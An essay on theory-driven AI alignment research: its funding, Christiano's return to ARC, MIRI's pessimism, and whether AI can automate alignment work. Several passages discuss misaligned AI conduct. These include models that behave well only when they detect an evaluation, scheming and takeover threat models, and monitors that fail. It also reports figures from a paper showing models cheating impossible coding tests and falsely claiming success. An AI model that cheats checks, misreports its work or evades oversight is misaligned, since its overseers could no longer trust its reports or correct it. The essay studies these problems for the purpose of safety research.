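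*Steve Petersen seeking funding* asks for $12,000 a semester so that Petersen, a philosopher who works on a theory of abstraction, can teach less and do more research. The appeal connects his theory to Wentworth's and Eisenstat's. Resolution's grant is more than 13,000 times the amount requested per semester. The comparison is a little unfair, since Petersen already has a university salary, but it shows how unevenly money is distributed among people working on related problems.

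Other agenda leaders have found steadier support. Funding from ARIA, UK AISI, Coefficient Giving and the Survival and Flourishing Fund together supports about three researchers in Kosoy's programme. ARIA also backs Dovetail. Both groups have a defined programme that a grant-maker can assess, which the former MIRI team lacked as a group. Its members had not agreed on a leader or a shared agenda, and some of their supporters thought they should not try to.

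### Christiano's return to ARC and his seat at OpenAI

Christiano has moved between a company, a nonprofit and the government. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and then founded ARC. He later joined the US AI Safety Institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates frontier models. In August 2026 he returned to ARC as executive director, and Hilton stayed on as vice-president of research. Christiano expects ARC to grow rapidly. He planned to spend his first six months back mainly on its research, while still working for CAISI one day a week.

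In September, the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the OpenAI company, also appointed him to its board and to the committee that oversees safety and security across OpenAI. He attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer. At CAISI, he has to recuse himself from everything that concerns OpenAI and from all model evaluations. He had worked on such evaluations there, so his new influence at OpenAI makes him somewhat less useful in government.

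In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) says he is neither endorsing nor criticising OpenAI's safety practices. He thinks the industry, including OpenAI, is not on course to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level, and that OpenAI could reduce that risk a good deal if it acted well. He asks outsiders to judge the company by behaviour and results they can verify.

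No theorist from MIRI or FHI sat on a comparable committee, with authority over a leading developer's safety practices, while those institutes did their main work on alignment, though Bostrom could persuade the public that the problem was serious and Yudkowsky had many readers in the industry. Still, Christiano's appointment is weak evidence that OpenAI accepts ARC's standard. In its announcement, the Foundation praises his government experience and his work on reinforcement learning from human feedback, now a common method of training a model on people's judgements of its answers. It mentions ARC, but not the worst-case criterion or heuristic arguments.

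### Old homes, new homes and their funders

Of the three institutions most closely associated with theory-first work in 2021, only ARC still does it as its main work. Most of the other large programmes are new. ARIA, UK AISI, LawZero and Resolution all announced theirs between 2024 and 2026.

The newer institutions can also change quickly. UK AISI's team lost several researchers to Resolution about a year after publishing its agenda, and ARIA has already changed direction. A government can provide far more money than MIRI's donors did, but it has not yet shown that it can keep a theory group together as long as MIRI did.

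The new homes also share many of the same funders.

| Funder | Theory-related work it supports or has supported |
|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy | MIRI, Resolution, Kosoy's agenda, Guaranteed Safe AI, Scientist AI |
| ARIA | Safeguarded AI, CORAL, Dovetail, Scientist AI, the Alignment Project |
| UK AISI | Its own alignment team, Kosoy's agenda, LawZero and other projects through the Alignment Project |
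| Survival and Flourishing Fund | MIRI, AFFINE, Kosoy's agenda, Guaranteed Safe AI |
| OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services | The Alignment Project |

Coefficient Giving, one of the field's largest funders, also paid for the Shallow Review, which provides the main count of researchers in the field. This shows how few sources of money there are, though it does not make the count wrong. If Coefficient Giving and the British government both stopped funding this work, most of the theorists in this table would have to look for jobs. MIRI's theorists had depended even more heavily on one organisation, and lost their jobs when its leaders changed their minds.

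AI developers have begun to pay for some of this research, and OpenAI has also worked with ARC on mechanistic estimators. Using the results to train or release a model would be a much bigger step. Resolution's founders write that no existing theory nonprofit has yet changed how anyone trains frontier models, and that doing so themselves in the next two or three years would be very hard.

The theorists' biggest practical success came from a different kind of work, reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Irving and Christiano both helped develop while they were at AI companies. Developers adopted it because it made models more useful. It does not provide the assurance that either Irving or Christiano now wants, and it would fail ARC's worst-case criterion. Developers have had no similar commercial reason to adopt a heuristic estimator or a debate protocol.

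Money from developers also makes it harder for theorists to stay independent of them. Resolution's founders considered joining an AI company for easier access to models, but decided against it because they expected the company's urgent work to crowd out unusual ideas. They also wanted to be free to raise the alarm if they found only obstacles to alignment. ARC has stayed a separate nonprofit too, although its executive director now helps oversee safety at one of the companies whose models ARC hopes to explain.

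## Whether a demanding criterion is worth pursuing when time is short

When Christiano returned to ARC in August 2026, he thought its most ambitious plans would probably fail. He still considered them a better use of his time than more urgent work on AI risk. His argument has five premises:

1. Existing methods of aligning and controlling AI may break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. Christiano puts the chance at 20–30%.
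2. If they do, people will probably be able to delay more powerful AI by months or years, but not by decades.
3. Researchers can do much of the work on a new method now, without waiting to see how the existing ones fail.
4. AI assistants will help, but not enough to make this early work unnecessary.
5. ARC's theory has a real chance of supplying the new method. Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time.

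Only the estimate of ARC's chances is specific to ARC. Kosoy or Resolution could use the rest of the argument to defend their own programmes.

### Existing methods may break down

Christiano uses "break down" to mean that developers can no longer get competitive work out of an AI without it taking over. He worries that existing methods would fail together. Much current research tries to shape how a model generalises from its training, but very capable models may learn to do whatever training rewards, however developers adjust the details. All of this research would then fail at once. Other researchers build monitoring systems, which stop working when people can't recognise a malicious action even after another AI points it out. Tests might still reveal that a model was misaligned, but developers would have no reliable way to fix it.

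Tests could also mislead, because current models often detect when someone is evaluating them. An AI whose goal was for companies to use it as widely as possible would behave well in every test, so further training might make it more capable without changing that goal.

The best reason for a worst-case criterion is that ordinary training may not produce a well-behaved model. A method that meets the criterion doesn't depend on training producing one, so it could still work when other methods fail. Christiano expects ARC's methods, if ARC can develop them, to work even if ordinary training always produces models that tailor their behavior to the reward.

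One reader thought Christiano's 20–30% was far too low. The reader argued that companies mostly align models by adjusting their training environments, that this doesn't work properly even now, and that no technique in use has a real chance of working on much stronger systems. Christiano counts those adjustments among the existing methods and gives them better odds of working. If the reader is right, the world needs a new method even more than Christiano thinks.

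Christiano says another of the main arguments against working on a project like ARC is that existing methods might be good enough in principle, but an AI might take over anyway because developers applied them badly. He also puts the overall risk of an AI takeover at roughly 20–30%, but says the match is partly a coincidence. A breakdown of existing methods may be neither necessary nor sufficient for a takeover.

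The same total risk can therefore have very different causes, as these invented figures show.

| Main source of risk | Takeover where methods break down (25% of cases) | Takeover where methods could work (75% of cases) | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits of the methods | Half of these cases, or 12.5 points | A tenth of these cases, or 7.5 points | 20% |
| Poor implementation | A fifth of these cases, or 5 points | A fifth of these cases, or 15 points | 20% |

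If a new method helped only where the existing ones break down, it could remove at most 12.5 points of risk in the top row and 5 in the bottom row. Christiano accepts much of this objection. He thinks technical people should by default work on reducing the risk of poor implementation. He also says most alignment research should aim at scientific understanding of AI, with a little effort on fundamentally new methods. His argument supports keeping a few theory groups going, but not moving the whole field into theory.

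### How much time a delay would buy

Christiano thinks that delaying uncontrollable AI by four years would be very hard and is less likely than not, even after dramatic evidence of danger. He also expects those years to be chaotic, with most people focused on immediate threats. If so, a group that had worked on theory in the calmer years beforehand would have an advantage.

Irving gives similar reasons for urgency. He told 80,000 Hours that superintelligence would most likely arrive within two to three years, though it could take ten. He wants AI companies and governments to slow down now, and thinks the agreement of fewer than ten people might be enough. But he expects even a successful agreement to slow progress without stopping it.

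In its April 2024 newsletter, MIRI said it wanted governments to halt frontier development "for a very long time". A halt of decades would remove much of the time pressure from Christiano's argument and give theorists the time that MIRI says they lack. But in a remark that a reader reposted under MIRI's strategy statement, Yudkowsky said that this civilisation would not solve alignment even with 30 to 50 years of hard work, because it cannot tell real alignment research from bogus research. He and Soares would rather enhance human intelligence first and leave alignment to the smarter people who result.

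### Whether work done now can matter

Christiano's evidence that people can prepare includes his own forecast from 2016. Before anyone had invented the transformer design behind today's language models, he suggested that a large neural network might imitate fast human thinking, and that adding memory, attention and reinforcement learning might then bring it to human level. He thinks this describes the AI of 2026 well, and he expects AI to change even less between now and the first broadly superhuman systems than it has since 2016.

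Christiano also doubts that researchers will learn much by watching existing methods fail. Suppose one model tries to break into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, because this would earn it a reward, and a much more capable model tries to take over the US government for the same reason. He thinks nothing conceptually surprising has to change between the two cases.

Irving supports this with an analogy from physics. An engineer can have a good theory of steel beams without a theory of atoms, and a theory of alignment might similarly do without the details of a particular network design. But some changes to AI systems could matter a great deal, and a theory developed in advance has to survive them. One reader asked Christiano, for example, whether ARC's approach would still apply to an AI that keeps learning after its release, so that its weights are no longer fixed.

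MIRI's pessimism is mainly an attack on the idea that such work can succeed in time. Its argument, as MIRI set it out in January 2024, runs roughly as follows:

1. AI systems smarter than people may arrive soon. In a poll in autumn 2023, MIRI's researchers gave a median of nine years for artificial general intelligence.
2. People understand far less about aligning such systems than they will need to.
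3. Most alignment researchers, in MIRI's view, either work on questions beside the main difficulties or assume those difficulties away.
4. The field is therefore very unlikely to solve the problem before somebody builds the systems.

Soares compares solving alignment to mastering an ordinary scientific field, and doesn't claim that the technical problem is extraordinarily hard. The complication, in his view, is that people have to master it before they have spent much time working with generally intelligent machines, since an early accident could kill everyone. He lost hope because hardly anybody seemed to be working on the hard parts. By December 2024, MIRI considered a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction extremely likely unless governments suspended frontier research.

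One reader replied that only about 10 to 20 people had ever tried an original approach, and that many of them started from the same assumptions. The reader thought a change of concepts might solve alignment within ten years, much as Einstein made it pointless to look for the ether, the medium in which physicists thought light travelled, after they had spent decades searching for it in the late nineteenth century. Irving is hopeful for much the same reason. He thinks a good theorist might make progress in six months or a year if the missing ideas are fairly shallow mathematics that nobody has looked for.

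The failure of such a small group is only weak evidence that the problem is intractable. But Einstein is a selective example, because people remember the problems solved by a sudden insight and forget the rest. The reply shows that fast progress is possible, but not that it is likely.

Another reader had argued with MIRI in 2011, when it seemed too sure that it could solve alignment quickly, and now accused it of being too sure of the opposite. Not all of MIRI's staff agreed with the new strategy either. In the statement itself, Lisa Thiergart argued that research was MIRI's greater advantage in the medium to long term, and that MIRI could use its experience in agent foundations to develop theoretical frameworks for regulators.

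Some of MIRI's argument has weakened since 2024. More people, with far more money, now work on what Soares would probably regard as the hard parts. Yudkowsky's complaint about bogus research also applies less to ARC than to most groups, because anyone can compare a mechanistic estimate with the results of sampling. But a good estimate of a network's output wouldn't show that ARC's larger plan was sound. The timing has also become worse for the theorists, since nine years from late 2023 is 2032, several years later than Irving now expects superintelligence.

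MIRI's pessimism can also lead people to a bad argument for theory, which is that if MIRI is right they are doomed anyway, so they might as well assume it is wrong. This argument ignores the halt that MIRI proposes. If research is hopeless but a halt has some chance, people who want to reduce the risk should work toward a halt.

### What a 10% chance is worth

Christiano thinks ARC's success depends mainly on two claims. The first is that the no-coincidence principle holds for neural networks, meaning that their behaviour has good explanations, and he thinks this is very likely true. The second is that explaining a behaviour is not much harder than finding it, and he gives this less than even odds. Mathematicians have found and explained many surprising patterns by hand. Gradient descent finds much more complicated patterns, and ARC hopes that a similar search can also find the explanations.

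If the two bets have a 90% and a 40% chance of holding, both hold 36% of the time. An overall chance of 10% then means that ARC would finish in time in a little over a quarter of those cases. To finish, ARC would have to find explanations automatically and efficiently, extend the method to models trained on real-world data, and answer questions about those models that sampling could never settle.

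Christiano thinks that success would reduce the risk of a takeover by a lot, and that ARC's work over the next few years makes success considerably more likely. He estimates that this work, along with some smaller benefits, would reduce the risk by about 2% of its present value, for example from 20% to 19.6%. He doesn't give the intermediate figures, but these would produce the same result:

10% (chance of success) × 40% (share of that chance due to work done now) × 10 points (reduction if success halves the risk) = 0.4 points

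The risk falls by only 0.4 percentage points because ARC fails in most cases, which leaves the risk at 20%. That reduction is still a 1 in 250 chance of preventing a takeover, which is a lot for a small organisation to achieve. If similar projects each cut the remaining risk by 2%, about 34 of them would halve it.

The estimate depends on its inputs, and nobody has a track record of predicting this kind of research. Matolcsi put ARC's chance of success at roughly zero. If the chance were 1% instead of 10%, the reduction would be 0.04 points and other projects might look better. One reader also pointed out a possible harm. If ARC found compact explanations of how models do difficult things, developers could use them to build more capable models more cheaply.

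Christiano adds that the bet is specific enough for failure to be noticeable. If ARC is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant probability that it will know within 6 to 12 months. People could then move to other work, which would limit the time lost on a long shot. He is also prepared to give up on any method that doesn't scale as well as training itself. To get an early answer, however, ARC would have to decide in advance what counts as failure, because bad estimators do not refute its matching sampling principle.

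Chess offers some intermediate goals. ARC could first try to estimate White's chance of winning from a given position when both sides play random moves, more accurately than by playing out sample games. Christiano thinks this is probably very tractable. ARC could then take a small network that evaluates positions for a chess program and explain why its scores match the results of games. Christiano thinks that would be perhaps halfway to explaining a large language model.

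### What an analysis of weights cannot supply

One critic doubted that even complete success would help as much as Christiano expects. The critic described alignment as a relation between a model, the people it serves, their purposes and the situation. Following an instruction to the letter can be helpful in one setting and negligent in another, even if the model's weights are the same in both. Similarly, judging whether an employee acted as a manager intended requires knowing why the manager made the request, whether the manager was mistaken and whether there was time to ask. A full account of how a network computes its answers would not show which parts of the computation matter to anyone.

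Another reader suggested dividing the problem in two. ARC's theory could predict what a model will do in a new situation, and people would still have to say what they want it to do. Dividing it this way means accepting much of the criticism, and it fits ARC's own plan, in which the target for alignment is a separate part that has barely been started.

Elsewhere in the discussion, Christiano explains how far he thinks ARC could get without a theory of human purposes. The word "trying" would never appear in the output of ARC's method. If a chess program stopped trying to win, the method's estimate of the program's chance of winning would fall. Similarly, people could ask how likely they would be to find something horribly wrong if they investigated what an AI was doing. That probability should rise sharply when the AI starts a takeover attempt.

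An AI might instead take over in a way that no ordinary investigation would reveal. People could ask what they would find if they shut down every AI at the most incriminating moment and investigated thoroughly. Christiano thinks a reliable answer would give ARC most of what it wants, but he doesn't consider this approach bulletproof. ARC would eventually need a way to refer to the diamond itself, as the cause of what the cameras show. He says his account of how to do this is far from complete.

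His reply is fairly convincing for catastrophes, because people with very different values would recognise one. It is less convincing for the critic's everyday cases, where two sensible managers might look at the same evidence and disagree about what the employee should have done.

### Whether AI will do the theory

Christiano's premise about AI assistants is now itself disputed. AI systems already contribute to this kind of mathematics. GPT-6 Astra improved Kosoy and Pathak's regret bound, and an internal OpenAI model disproved one of ARC's conjectures. ARC is hiring someone to automate its research as quickly as possible. If AI could soon do years of theory in a few weeks, starting early would gain very little.

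In both cases, people had chosen the problem and a mathematician could check the answer. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) calls such tasks crisp. Other tasks are fuzzy, meaning nobody can state exactly what a good answer is and experts may reasonably disagree. Judging whether an experiment on a small model reveals anything about a superhuman one is a fuzzy task, and people may be consistently bad at it.

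Bowkis and colleagues consider a common plan in which AI agents help to align their successors. At each stage, agents and people assess how likely it is that the next, more capable model is scheming, which means pursuing a hidden goal. If the assessment is reassuring, developers use that model to help align the one after it. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this plan could produce a convincing but false assessment even if the present agents are not scheming.

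One reason is that developers train agents on human approval, so the mistakes that remain tend to be those that reviewers miss. Agents may also make mistakes that no person would, such as putting the word "scheming" in the file name of a test for scheming, which would reveal the test to the model taking it. Current systems also overstate what they have done. Bowkis and colleagues report that, when given impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of samples. Neither model is the newest any more, and such cheating is fairly easy to catch in coding tasks, but it would be harder to catch in a long argument about alignment.

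In the discussion of Christiano's return to ARC, a participant claimed to have explained ARC's 432-parameter network, which ARC itself only partly understands, and posted a summary written by an AI model. In the summary, the calculated accuracy matched the sampled accuracy to six decimal places. Sampling introduces random error, so an independent calculation should not match that closely unless the sample included tens of billions of inputs. The calculation may have reused the sampled results, but most readers could not check because the code was private.

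Even if every piece of research is correct, people can combine the pieces wrongly. Suppose a new model has a 50% chance of scheming, and ten papers each report a result that is three times as likely if the model isn't scheming. If the papers are independent, the chance of scheming falls to about 1 in 59,000. But if all ten rely on one theory of how models behave, the theory has a 5% chance of being wrong, and a scheming model would be just as likely to produce the same results if it is wrong, then the chance of scheming is nearly 5%. AI agents with the same weights and training data are especially likely to share such assumptions.

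Scientists usually correct errors like these by trying things and seeing what goes wrong. Irving argues that this works much better for making AI capable than for making it safe. While developing AlphaGo, DeepMind sometimes trained a version that looked superhuman when it played copies of itself but lost badly to a person. The researchers noticed, changed something and tried again. If developers get alignment wrong in a superhuman system, they may not get another try.

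Bowkis and colleagues see two main ways to train agents for fuzzy work. Developers could train them on similar tasks that people can check and rely on the skill carrying over, which requires predicting how training generalises. Or they could use a method such as debate to break a hard judgement into easier ones, which requires combining uncertain answers that depend on each other. Existing debate methods do not do this well. Theorists are now working on both problems, so safe automation may depend on some of the theory it is supposed to produce. This supports Christiano's premise, though Bowkis and colleagues have an interest in the conclusion. Two of them, Irving and Pfau, went on to found Resolution.

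Irving nevertheless expects automation to favour theory over experiments, because developers can train AI to find proofs without relying on human approval. He imagines people trying out definitions while AI systems propose conjectures and then prove them or find counterexamples. This is consistent with the paper, which is about the judgements that remain after the checkable work is done. A single theorem could also replace many overlapping experiments and leave fewer pieces of evidence to combine, but checking its proof cannot show whether its assumptions describe a real network.

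Christiano worries more about conceptual research, which a computer cannot check. He fears that AI's conceptual work may remain "slop", good enough to impress in the short term but not to build on. Even a correct AI solution might take people too long to understand and trust during a crisis. Yudkowsky goes further, arguing that people who can't recognise good alignment research could not supervise an AI that does it.

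How much automation helps therefore depends on how much of the work is choosing the right definitions, and how soon AI gets good at choosing them. Irving thinks people overestimate the chance that AI will remain good only at tasks with checkable answers. But he knew of no published curve showing its progress on tasks without them, and wished there were one.
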